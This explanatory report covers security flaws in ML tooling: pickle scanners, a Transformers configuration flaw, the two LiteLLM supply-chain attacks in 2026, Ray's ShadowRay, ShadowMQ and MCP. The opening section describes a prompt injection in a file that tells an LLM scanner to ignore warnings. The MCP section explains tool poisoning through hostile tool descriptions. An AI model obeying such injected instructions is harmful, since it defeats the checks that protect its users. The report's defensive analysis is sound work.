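DITTO's accuracy depends on which language model makes the judgement. With the default, a DeepSeek model, it caught all 92 malicious files in each of three runs. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24, mostly demonstrations that ran a harmless command, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. In seven of the default model's 20 false alarms, its explanation described normal loading, but it still classified the file as malicious.

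The file's contents also become part of the language model's input, so an attacker can try prompt injection. Qin and colleagues planted one message telling the model to ignore warnings, and DITTO still detected the attack. This is encouraging, but a real attacker could try thousands of messages against a copy of the tool.

A perfect score on 92 files is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a scanner that misses one malicious file in 30 would still have about a 4 percent chance of catching all 92. Using the score to predict future performance also assumes that future attacks will resemble the old ones.

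Pradhan and colleagues made the 3,000 malicious files in the ShadowPickle test by inserting about 20 prepared pieces of hostile code per type into 1,000 models, so many of the files share the same hostile code. All three types also require the victim to install a package or download an extra file along with the model. The type that gets past PyTorch's restricted loader replaces the code behind a permitted name, which works only if the victim has first installed the attacker's package. A hostile package can generally run code without a model file, so the loader does not seem to deserve most of the blame. Kellas and colleagues exclude tampered libraries from their threat model for PickleBall. The attack is still plausible, since many model pages include instructions to install particular packages.

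Attackers have other general ways to get past scanners. They can choose a dangerous function that isn't on the denylist, reach a listed function indirectly, or put the harmful part in a second file that loads later. They can also package the data so that the framework finds it but the scanner doesn't. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all failed to analyse seven files of this kind. An early instruction can also change what a later one refers to, which defeats a scanner that reads each instruction on its own. ModelScan flagged neither of the two examples Qin and colleagues made.

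### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a company scans 1,000 pickle files, one of which is malicious. A scanner with a false-positive rate of 25.1 percent would flag about 251 of the 999 harmless files, while one with a rate of 0.7 percent would flag about seven. If both scanners also catch the malicious file, one alarm in 252 is real with the first scanner and one in eight with the second. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 42 hours with the first scanner and 80 minutes with the second.

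Both rates come from Qin and colleagues, but from different sets of files. The 25.1 percent is PickleScan's rate on 706 harmless files in a preliminary test. Of these, 685 had no valid Hugging Face scan result, and Hugging Face had wrongly labelled the other 21 unsafe. DITTO's 0.7 percent comes from the 959 harmless files in the main test. PickleScan's rate on those files was 28.7 percent, so the fairer comparison is about 287 false alarms per 1,000 harmless files for PickleScan against seven for DITTO. Neither set is a random sample of what a company would download.

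The rate of one malicious model in 1,000 is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a first estimate. Pradhan and colleagues cite a search with ModelTracer that found 14 malicious models among 12,793, or one in about 900, and another search that found 91 among roughly 760,000, or one in about 8,400. At the lower rate, even a scanner as precise as DITTO would raise nearly 60 false alarms for each real attack. The true rates may be higher, since ModelTracer missed almost half the malicious files that Kellas and colleagues tested it on.

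Ten minutes may also be too little. Hugging Face's scanner marked one harmless flair model as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues cleared it by reading its instructions and then checking the library's source code to confirm that the model needed them. A fifteen-person firm is more likely to ignore the warning or pick another model.

### Code in the configuration

If the engineer accepts only safetensors files, she avoids pickle. But she still needs the model's architecture and settings, which usually come from a configuration file in the same repository. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, fetches this file when she calls its `from_pretrained` function with a model's name. Some repositories also contain Python code, which Transformers should run only if she sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The setting is off by default, and some organisations forbid their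 staff to turn it on.

In February 2026, researchers at Pluto Security reported a way to run code with the setting off. Transformers copied every field of the downloaded configuration into an internal object, including private fields that no outsider should control. One private field chose the code for attention, the calculation a model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. If the field's value looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, Transformers would download a Python package from that repository and import it, which runs the package's code. The attacker needed a repository and one extra line in a configuration file naming it, and the attack worked even if the model's weights were harmless.

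The maintainers had seen part of the danger. Transformers already discarded the public version of this field when loading and left out the private version when saving, but it did not discard the private version when loading.

Pluto Security traces the flaw to a change in version 4.56.0, released on 29 August 2025, that was meant to simplify how the library selects attention code. Version 5.3.0 fixed it 187 days later. *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's narrower range is probably right, because OSV's list includes releases such as 0.1.2, which are much older than the feature that downloads attention code.

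Exploiting the flaw also required an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable Transformers versions over 27 weeks, but only about 1.7 million of kernels. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so neither figure gives the number of machines. Still, the gap suggests an attacker could have exploited only a small fraction of the installations. Pluto Security argues that these were the valuable ones, since kernels is common on servers with expensive processors and cloud passwords.

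The maintainers released the fix on 4 March 2026, within ten days of the report. The CVE became public on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Until then, the only public notice was a line in the release notes that mentioned a security vulnerability among several routine repairs, without giving its severity. The fix blocks two private fields by name and requires the user's permission for attention code from outside Hugging Face's own collection. Pluto Security would prefer an allowlist of the fields a configuration file may set, because a denylist misses any dangerous field that somebody adds later and forgets to list.

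Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar problem in three other libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. All three used Hydra, a tool from Meta that reads the name of a class and its arguments from a configuration and creates the object. Hydra also accepts the name of any function and calls it with the arguments in the configuration. Pickle is dangerous because it allows the same combination of import and call. Uni2TS and FlexTok loaded their weights only from safetensors, but this did not protect them because the call was specified in a settings file, not in the weights.

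Unit 42 reported the flaws to the vendors in April 2025. The FlexTok researchers changed their code in June, and Salesforce released a fix on 31 July for its flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-22584. NVIDIA fixed its flaw, CVE-2025-23304, in NeMo 2.3.2. The NeMo flaw appears to date from 2020 or earlier, and by January 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 700 models in NeMo's format.

Hydra's maintainers added a warning and a denylist of dangerous functions. Unit 42 found the list easy to bypass, because Python can often reach the same function under several names. NeMo's maintainers handled this better, with code that first checks the name against an allowlist, then imports the object and checks where it really came from.

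As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attack that used any of these three flaws. This may be because attackers don't need them, more than because they are hard to exploit. Pluto Security describes a Hugging Face repository that reached the top of the site's trending list in 2026 and was downloaded about 244,000 times in under 18 hours. It contained a password-stealing program that victims had to start themselves.

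In October 2025, Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face rely on, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. Some of those uses are surely harmless, but the engineer can't check them all. A signature on the model would help her confirm who published it, but not whether its settings are safe. Pluto Security advises loading models in an isolated process that has no passwords and no outgoing network connection. Hostile code could still tamper with the model it arrived with, but there would be little for it to steal and no way to send stolen data out.

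## What happens when a package that many projects update automatically is compromised?

The heat pump firm's release pipeline might rebuild the chat service every night, using a script that installs LiteLLM without specifying a version. The installer then fetches the newest release from PyPI, and the release's code runs on a machine that holds the firm's passwords. If attackers publish a release under LiteLLM's name, the firm will install it without anyone deciding to. Attackers did this in March and October 2026. After the March attack, LiteLLM's maintainers rebuilt their release pipeline to prevent a repeat, but in October the attackers published their malware through the new pipeline.

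Similar attacks had hit machine learning projects before. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a package to PyPI with the same name as one that PyTorch's nightly test builds needed, and installers fetched it instead of the real one from PyTorch's own server. In December 2024, attackers used a specially written branch name to run commands in the release pipeline of Ultralytics, the company behind several YOLO image-recognition models. They then published versions of its software that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers.

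### A poisoned scanner in March

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace Trivy's breach to an automated workflow on the code-hosting site GitHub. The workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which starts it when somebody opens a pull request and can give it the project's stored credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that programs use to log in). If such a workflow also runs code from the pull request, a stranger can steal the credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) advises maintainers to avoid this trigger.

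On 19 March, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), a group called TeamPCP used one of Trivy's service accounts to publish a malicious version of the scanner. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub workflows. A tag is a readable name for one version of the code, and anybody with enough rights can move it to different code. A project that requested an older version of the add-on by its tag could therefore have run the new malware. PyPI recommends identifying such tools by commit hash instead, because a hash identifies only one version of the code.

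LiteLLM's maintainers ran the Trivy scanner in their release pipeline and believe the compromise started there, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. The poisoned scanner exposed a token for publishing on PyPI. Five days after the attack on Trivy, the attackers used LiteLLM's publishing rights to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The maintainers later checked their main source code and found nothing malicious, so reviewing LiteLLM's pull requests would not have revealed the attack.

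The malware collected cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and the SSH keys that engineers use to log in to other machines, according to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). It was in a `.pth` file, which Python processes every time it starts, so a Python program on the same machine could trigger it without using LiteLLM.

The way the malware started also led to its discovery. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a developer named McMahon found the file after his computer ran out of memory. The malware had started a second Python process, which processed the `.pth` file and started a third, and so on. He published his findings on the site of FutureSearch, an AI company, and the news spread within the hour. The discovery might have taken longer if the attackers had tested their program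 a little better.

### Counting the installations

PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. The malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, allowing for rounding, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times.

PyPI estimates from download counts that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations were unpinned. LiteLLM normally had 15 to 20 million downloads a week, or about 1,700 a minute. The malicious versions were downloaded 119,000 times in 152 minutes, or about 780 times a minute, which is 46 percent of the usual rate. The calculation assumes that the download rate during the attack was close to the weekly average, and that everyone who got a malicious version had asked for the newest one. The estimate also measures the share of downloads, not users. A firm that rebuilds its service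 200 times a day counts 200 times as much as one that rebuilds it daily, and firms that rebuild often may be more likely to automate their updates.

The same calculation gives a lower share for October. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports that, according to the cloud security company Wiz, the October release was downloaded about 49,000 times in 101 minutes. LiteLLM then had about 23 million downloads a week, so the malicious release was downloaded at about 21 percent of the usual rate. More users may have pinned their versions after March. But the two download counts come from different organisations, and the October attack began at about four in the morning in California, so the drop may have other causes.

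A user's risk depends heavily on how often they install the newest version. If installations are timed independently of the attack, the chance of installing the malware is the length of the attack divided by the interval between installations. The table uses attack lengths of 152 minutes for March and 104 minutes for October, the longer of two published times for the October attack.

| Installs the newest version | March | October | At least one |
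|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Once a day | 10.6% | 7.2% | 17.0% |
| Once a week | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Every four weeks | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

If the heat pump firm had rebuilt its service nightly at a random hour, it would have had about a one in six chance of installing malware from this one library in 2026. Updating by hand every four weeks would have reduced the chance to less than one in 150.

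Removing the malicious versions did not protect people who had already installed them. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A link to a domain does not prove that the attackers entered that company's systems, but each company on the list had to find out what the archive contained.

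### The new pipeline and its reviewers

LiteLLM's maintainers stopped all releases while they reviewed their publishing process. They resumed with version 1.83.0, released from a rebuilt pipeline. According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*, the main change was to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments. This was a sensible fix, because the old arrangement had let a scanner reach a publishing credential.

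According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the maintainers had added further controls by October. They made releases from a private repository and signed their Docker images (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). Publishing also required an account that worked only from one laptop in the office.

The company also paid outsiders to look for flaws. As LiteLLM (2026) reported in *Vulnerability Disclosures and Ongoing Hardening*, the security firm Veria Labs audited the gateway after the March attack. Version 1.83.0 fixed a critical flaw that let callers bypass the login check, but only if an administrator had turned on a setting that is off by default. It also fixed two serious flaws that required a valid key to exploit. A new bug bounty, which pays people who report vulnerabilities, covered supply-chain attacks and access to the gateway without a key. Someone soon used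 it to report an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks callers' keys.

This work made the gateway safer, but the October attackers used a password that LiteLLM's staff had published by accident, so they did not need a flaw in the gateway.

### The October attack

On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key for a deployment of the company's experimental Agent Platform, which runs coding agents. The team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Jensen and Wang trace the October release to this key, and The Vanguard USA gives the steps from their analysis.

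The attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the mistake. The platform opened pull requests on GitHub automatically, using a token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The company could have created a separate account for the platform, with access only to the repositories it needed. Because it hadn't, the attacker who extracted the token had an owner's rights over every repository. The attacker then added workflows that sent out stored secrets, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.

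Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its rule about the office laptop so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. IT-Administrator reports that the company wanted two engineers to be able to deliver bug fixes to customers daily. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes the company's explanation, a "temporary push for more frequent releases".

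Requiring two people's approval protects well against one dishonest or careless engineer, but much less well against an attacker who can collect several engineers' tokens from the same place. The laptop rule might have stopped this attack, but the attacker had already used the owner's token to switch off the protection on a branch of the code, and so might also have been able to change the approval rule.

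The altered workflow took its source code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. The pipeline processed this code like any other release and published it as version 1.107.0 on 21 October. In *What we are changing after October 21*, LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malware. The attacker used a third account to delete the workflow's records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

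On the day of the attack, LiteLLM at first believed that the tokens had come from the logs of an internal gateway and suspected a recently patched vulnerability. Help Net Security and IT-Administrator reported this version. Two days later, after finishing its investigation, the company withdrew parts of this account. Anyone who had read only the first reports might have spent those days searching their gateway's logs, when looking for old keys in public repositories was a more useful precaution.

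The new malware also ran whenever Python started. According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), the attacker had added three files to the installation package, and one of them started a second program that checked every hour for new code to download and run. Running `pip show litellm` to check for the bad version would have set off the malware again, because pip is a Python program. LiteLLM therefore told users to delete the files from the command line first.

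The malware searched for cloud and developer credentials. On gateways it also queried the database table that holds the passwords for model providers, so one infected gateway could expose the accounts of every team that used it. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, so a firm that waited until the next morning to replace its credentials would have been too late. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense.

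### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a program calculates the file's hash and combines it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. This is useful when users download from a mirror or registry that an attacker may have broken into.

A valid signature doesn't show that anybody at LiteLLM had looked at version 1.107.0 or wanted to release it. The pipeline signed whatever it built, and an attacker was running the pipeline. A user who checked the signature on the malicious Docker image would have correctly concluded that the image came from LiteLLM's pipeline.

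A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where and how a release was built. PyPI points out that users can use attestations to notice when a release did not come through a project's usual workflow. This would help against an attack like the one in March, where the attackers uploaded files directly with a stolen token. But it works only if the project's earlier releases had attestations to compare with, and PyPI lists LiteLLM among the projects that adopted its attestation system after the attack.

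In October, the build records for the Docker image listed its source as Berri-AI/litellm, while the real repository is BerriAI/litellm. A program that accepted only the exact name of the real repository would have rejected the image, but one that checked only for a valid signature would have accepted it. A person skimming the records could easily miss the hyphen. The attacker had an owner's rights and could probably have put the malware in a branch of the real repository, so that the name was correct and the image passed both checks.

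Comparing the package with the public source code might have worked better. The source code GitHub listed for version 1.107.0 was clean. The three added files appeared only in the packages, so an automatic comparison of file names could have found them. Comparing everything else is harder, because LiteLLM now contains compiled parts and the release came in seven builds for different operating systems. Two compilations of the same source often differ slightly unless the maintainers have worked to make them identical.

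LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October. From 15 November it used keyless signing instead of a stored key. In keyless signing, the pipeline proves its identity to an outside service and gets a short-lived certificate. This leaves no long-lived key for an attacker to steal, but an attacker who controls the pipeline can still get a valid signature.

### Short-lived publishing credentials

Trusted Publishing is PyPI's replacement for stored publishing tokens. A maintainer first tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub or another supported platform gives it a signed statement of its identity. PyPI checks the statement and returns a short-lived token.

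An ordinary PyPI token works until someone revokes it, so a thief can wait to use it. Trusted Publishing issues short-lived tokens, which a thief would have to use almost immediately. It would probably have stopped the March attack in the form it took, because a stolen token would have expired during the five days between the attack on Trivy and the malicious upload. A more determined attacker could have published from inside the pipeline while a token was valid, but isolating the scanner makes that difficult too.

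LiteLLM was using Trusted Publishing in October. PyPI accepted the release because the request came from the workflow that the maintainers had registered. The attacker got in with an old master key and GitHub tokens, which Trusted Publishing does not replace.

### Lock files

A lock file would have protected users in both attacks. It records a version and a hash for every package, so an installer that follows it ignores new releases and rejects any file that has changed. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` is not enough because it records versions without hashes. In March, LiteLLM's own Docker image was not affected by the malware because the maintainers had pinned its dependencies.

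The protection stops whenever somebody updates the lock file. If the heat pump firm's engineer had done this during either attack, the tool would have recorded the malicious version with its correct hash, and every later build would have tried to install that version. Docker tags such as `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` have to move to new images to be useful, and in October all three pointed to the malicious image. She could avoid this by specifying the image's hash instead of a tag.

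A locked version can also become unavailable. During the March attack, PyPI quarantined every version of LiteLLM, including the safe ones. A firm that had locked a safe version couldn't have downloaded it from PyPI until the quarantine ended, so it would have needed its own copy to rebuild its service before then.

A project can avoid these problems by leaving out the dependency. On 11 May, security researchers found malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, one of them the official client library for the model provider Mistral. LiteLLM did not expose its users to that attack because it sends requests to Mistral directly and doesn't install the library. However, its maintainers have to write and update the code for those requests themselves.

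### Waiting three days

An installation delay, also called a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore any release younger than a chosen age. PyPI gives three days as an example. Users of the installer uv can set this delay with one line in a settings file, and PyPI expected pip, Python's standard installer, to offer the same setting from April 2026.

A three-day delay would have protected users from the compromised PyPI packages in both attacks, because PyPI removed the March versions after two and a half hours and the October version after less than two. It would not have protected anyone who used the Docker images, since pip and uv don't control those. The October images stayed available for 2 hours and 34 minutes. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) described the malware at 13:41 UTC, but people could still download it from Docker's registry for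 nearly forty minutes afterward. Users' delays also don't protect the maintainers' pipeline, where both attackers got the access they needed.

One worry about delaying updates is that if everybody waits, nobody will notice the malware. The March attack partly supports this worry, because McMahon found the malware by installing it. In the October attack, however, several security companies detected the malware within six minutes of publication, according to TecnoAndroid. Companies that examine new releases on PyPI do not need a victim to report a crash first. PyPI then took more than an hour and a half to remove the package, so faster removal would have protected more people than faster detection. PyPI can automatically quarantine a package once enough trusted reporters have flagged it. It did this for telnyx, another package compromised in March, but the quarantine still came almost two hours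 after the first report. A three-day delay would not stop malware that security companies cannot recognise by examining it and that does nothing visible for a week.

The delay is riskier when the new release is an urgent repair. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*, describe the SQL injection flaw from the bug bounty, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Version 1.83.7, which fixed it, was public by 21 April, when the company mentioned it in a post about another flaw. A user with a three-day delay could therefore have installed it by 24 April. The company posted about the SQL injection flaw on 29 April, although the formal advisory was out somewhat earlier. The dates are clearer for a second repair. Version 1.84.0, released on 14 May, fixed a flaw that could let strangers into the gateway's management pages under certain conditions, and the company announced that flaw on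 1 June. A user who waited three days would have had that version 15 days before the announcement.

Waiting added little risk in that case because LiteLLM released the fix well before describing the flaw. If a project publishes both on the same day, everyone who delays updates by three days runs software with a publicly known flaw for that time. In the simple model of open flaws, adding three days to *W* raises the average number only from 1.07 to 1.11. But those three days are probably more dangerous than three days before anyone knew about the flaw, because attackers can now use the patch to find it.

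PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose dependency updates automatically, ignore the delay by default for security updates. This exception helps only when the tools can identify an update as a security fix. Hugging Face's fix for the configuration flaw in Transformers had no CVE for its first 81 days, so a tool that relies on published advisories would probably have treated it as an ordinary release and waited. The wait seems tolerable for a fix that few people know about, though anyone studying the code could have worked out what it repaired.

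Delaying automatic updates gives less protection against ordinary bugs, because maintainers usually leave the faulty release on PyPI and publish a better one after it. LiteLLM's version 1.100.0, which the maintainers marked as stable on 5 September, had a fault that could use up a server's memory when both the model provider and a supporting database failed. One customer's service broke down repeatedly, and a single process grew to 61 gigabytes. The repaired version came out on 9 September. With a three-day delay, an automatic installer would have fetched the faulty version on the 8th and the repaired one on the 12th, leaving the faulty version running for four days, the same as without the delay. The delay would have helped only if somebody had heard about the problem in the meantime and skipped that version.

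The heat pump firm's engineer already needs about three days to test a new version, so she could test during the delay and lose no time. She would have to override the delay on the test machine, which might then install malware. That machine should therefore hold no real passwords or customer data and be unable to publish anything.

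## Why does new serving and agent software repeat old security errors?

Programmers learned long ago that a network service should check who is making a request before carrying it out, yet much of the software for running models and agents was released without that check. A firm that installs a genuine, unaltered copy of such software can therefore still let strangers run code on its machines.

New serving and agent software repeats old security errors partly because individuals or small teams with little security expertise often run it. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent, describes this pattern in a class of network software that appeared within about two years. Many of the serious risks it lists are mundane, such as servers with no password that let anyone use expensive processors, and settings files that reveal keys. Yang,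 Zheng and colleagues also publish a scanner for these problems, so they have some interest in stressing them, but the history of Ray supports their description.

### Ray and the trusted network

Ray is an open-source program that divides a computation among a cluster of machines. Developers use it to train and run models too large for one machine. A user sends a job to the cluster's dashboard, and the cluster runs it. Until late 2025, open-source Ray had no way to check who had sent a job, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could run any program on the cluster.

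The security company Bishop Fox reported this to Ray's maker, Anyscale, in August 2023, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*. By the end of November, Ray had five new CVEs from three groups of researchers. Anyscale fixed four of the flaws but refused to call the fifth, the missing authentication (CVE-2023-48022), a vulnerability.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains the company's reasons. Ray is designed to run code that users send it, so someone already allowed to send jobs gains nothing from a bug that lets them run code. The security boundary therefore has to be outside the cluster, in the firewall and network settings. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but held back because it feared that users would rely on it too much and neglect network security. The company also accepted in the post that others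 might reasonably disagree, and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

Meanwhile, attackers were using the open interface. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, published in March 2024, describes hundreds of clusters under attackers' control. Most were running cryptocurrency miners or gave the attackers a remote command line. The researchers, who named the campaign ShadowRay, also found database passwords, SSH keys and access tokens on the machines. An attacker could have used some of the Hugging Face tokens to replace a company's published models and so reach its users.

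Oligo has strong evidence that the break-ins happened, because Ray's job history recorded the attackers' commands. Its claim that they had gone on for at least seven months is weaker. The first miner it noticed dated from 21 February 2024, and the earlier start date, 5 September 2023, seems to be when an attacker's server began accepting connections. Oligo also valued the machines and computing power that attackers might have taken over at almost a billion dollars, based on cloud prices of up to $858,480 a year per machine. That is roughly a year's rent for 1,165 of the most expensive machines, and the attackers surely earned much less.

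Anyscale replied that the victims had misconfigured their clusters, and it released a tool to check whether a cluster's ports were open to the internet. The tool was useful, although Anyscale acknowledged that it could miss ports that received traffic redirected by a firewall. But calling the clusters misconfigured blames users too much. According to Oligo Security, many ready-made deployment files made the dashboard accept connections from any network, and Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers, encouraged this too. Some users may have exposed their clusters by following the instructions.

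The disagreement also made the flaw harder to find. When a maker contests a CVE, the catalogue marks it as disputed, a label that favours neither side, and many scanners skip disputed entries. The OSV database had no entry for the flaw when Oligo looked, but it now has one. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and was still marked as disputed on 24 October 2026. For two years, users who did hear about the flaw had no fixed version to install.

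In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* that new groups were still getting in through the same interface and using Ray's own scheduler to spread malware to every machine in a cluster. The attackers used only about 60 percent of the processors so the owners would be less likely to notice, and rival groups removed each other's miners. GitLab took down the attackers' code repository on 5 November, but by 10 November they had another on GitHub. When that disappeared on 17 November, they opened a new one the same day.

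Anyscale added authentication in Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, almost two years after promising it. Saglam's *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025) explains that all parts of a cluster share a secret token and reject any request without it. Version 2.52.0 left this feature off unless the user changed a setting, but Saglam described it as opt-out, which could have led readers to think that upgrading was enough. The security company VulnCheck treated the default as a flaw in its own right and scored it 9.3 out of 10 (*Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*).

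A different flaw, CVE-2025-62593, weakened the case for relying on trusted networks, because an attacker could reach Ray through a browser inside the network. Developers often run Ray on their own laptops, where a web page open in the browser might try to send it a job. Ray tried to refuse such requests by checking what kind of program had sent them, but a page could disguise this in Firefox and Safari. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that a developer who visited a malicious page could therefore end up running an attacker's commands.

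Ray 2.52.0 fixed that flaw too. On 17 August 2026, 264 days later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. In versions up to 2.53.0, the improved browser check still covered only requests to create or change something, not requests to delete, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), so a web page could shut down a service or delete jobs. A required token would have helped against both flaws, because a web page from another site can't read it.

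Ray is adopting a safer default, token authentication, in stages. According to its current documentation, a developer who starts a new local cluster from a Python script gets a token automatically from version 2.59, but users of remote clusters still have to turn token authentication on. If nobody has created a token, the command that starts a cluster's main machine gives a warning and continues without authentication. Under the stricter rule in the documentation for version 2.61, token authentication is on for every cluster, and the same command fails if there is no token.

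The upgrade instructions help explain the delay. Every machine in the cluster and every program that connects to it needs the same token, and anything without it stops working. Software that collects performance figures from the cluster needs either the token or an explicit exception. If Anyscale had required a token in Ray's early versions, it would have disrupted far fewer users.

Anyscale was right that authentication would not make Ray safe on the open internet. Ray's tokens never expire, and they travel unencrypted unless the user sets up encryption separately. Ray's security guide still calls for keeping clusters on a controlled network, and Ray doesn't limit what each developer may do within a cluster. But the ShadowRay attackers got in by sending jobs to clusters that required no credentials, and requiring a token would have stopped them. Anyscale reasonably worried that authentication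 would create false confidence, but that was a poor reason to leave out a check that its own hosted service already had.

### Message code copied between servers

A large model may need several machines to answer one question, so the parts of the inference server have to pass messages between machines. Many servers do this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. The sender must convert each Python object to bytes, and the receiver must convert it back. Pickle does both with very little code, but a pickle can contain instructions, so anyone who can get a message to the receiver may be able to run code there. The heat pump firm's engineer could refuse every pickle model file and still have this problem, because the server also unpickles the messages between its parts.

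Researchers at Oligo Security found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and then in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, Modular's Max, vLLM and SGLang (eSecurity Planet, *ShadowMQ*). Lumelsky (2025) announced the results in *ShadowMQ* on 13 November. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw had spread because developers reused each other's code.

The copying is understandable, because the projects solve nearly the same problem, they publish their code, and working code from a large company looks like a safe starting point. The unsafe line also passes every ordinary test, since the test messages come from the program's own machines. But developers who copy the code don't necessarily learn what the original developers knew about where it was safe to use, and a vLLM user had no reason to think that CVE-2024-50050, the entry for Meta's flaw, affected them.

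vLLM eventually had its own entry, CVE-2025-30165. The flaw is in an older part of the program, the V0 engine, and only when one model runs across several machines. NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* explains that the secondary machines connect to a primary one and unpickle whatever arrives from it. An attacker would therefore first have to control the primary machine or impersonate it, which is much harder than sending a job to an open Ray dashboard. The reward would be control of the remaining machines.

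vLLM's maintainers decided not to repair the V0 engine. In their advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*, they explain that V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, that they expected few people to use it across several machines, and that a fix would require extensive changes. They advised anyone who did use it that way to keep the machines on a secure network.

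This resembles Anyscale's first answer on Ray, but vLLM's maintainers had a better case. The newer V1 engine doesn't have the flaw, so most users were already safe and the rest could switch to it. The users still at risk are those who turned V0 back on, perhaps because they needed a feature that V1 lacked. A scanner that only checks version numbers can't identify them, because the risk depends on a setting and on how many machines they use.

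### How the Model Context Protocol works

MCP gives tools a standard way to describe themselves to a language model. Its three parts are the model, a client (the program that runs the conversation, such as the heat pump firm's chat service) and one or more servers that provide tools. If a customer asks when a pump will arrive, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The client connects to the server for the order database and asks what tools it has. The server returns a list with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it needs.
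2. The client puts the list into the model's input, together with the customer's question.
3. The model produces a request to use the order-lookup tool with a particular order number.
4. The client sends the request to the server, which queries the database and returns the delivery date.
5. The client adds the date to the model's input, and the model writes an answer for the customer.

The model never contacts the server directly, so the client can refuse a request or ask a person to approve it, but only if its developers built in those options.

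The server's text reaches the model twice, first as tool descriptions and later as tool results. Yang and colleagues point out that the model treats a description as trusted, so a hostile server can put instructions there, an attack called tool poisoning. In a related attack, one server's description changes how the model uses another server's tool. A server can also show a harmless description, then replace it with a hostile one after the user approves it. These are forms of prompt injection, and older software had nothing quite like them.

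An MCP server is an ordinary program and can contain ordinary programming errors, such as command injection, in which a program puts a caller's text into an operating system command without checking it. Web programmers have known about this error for decades. It recurs in MCP servers because many are small wrappers around existing commands, and because their developers may think of the model as the caller. The model's request may contain text from a customer's document, so the server should check it at least as carefully as text sent directly by the customer.

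Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 without a standard way for a server to check what a client was authorized to do. A March 2025 revision added one for servers that clients reach over the web. It was based on OAuth, in which a login service gives the client a token with limited rights, so the client never handles the user's password. A June 2025 revision required clients to name the server they want a token for, which makes it harder for a hostile server to use the token elsewhere. Authorization was optional in both revisions. A server with a valid token can also still return a hostile description.

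These revisions did not cover the other common way to connect, called stdio. The client starts the server as a program on its own machine, and they exchange messages through the program's standard input and output. Outsiders can't connect over a network because stdio doesn't use one, so it is sufficient for a developer connecting a tool on their own laptop.

### Who should check the command?

A client needs a command, such as a program name and its options, to start a server over stdio. Anthropic's software kit for MCP runs whatever command the client gives it. On 15 April 2026, OX Security published an advisory that treated this as a command injection flaw. LiteLLM lists it as CVE-2026-30623 and describes it as a flaw in Anthropic's kit.

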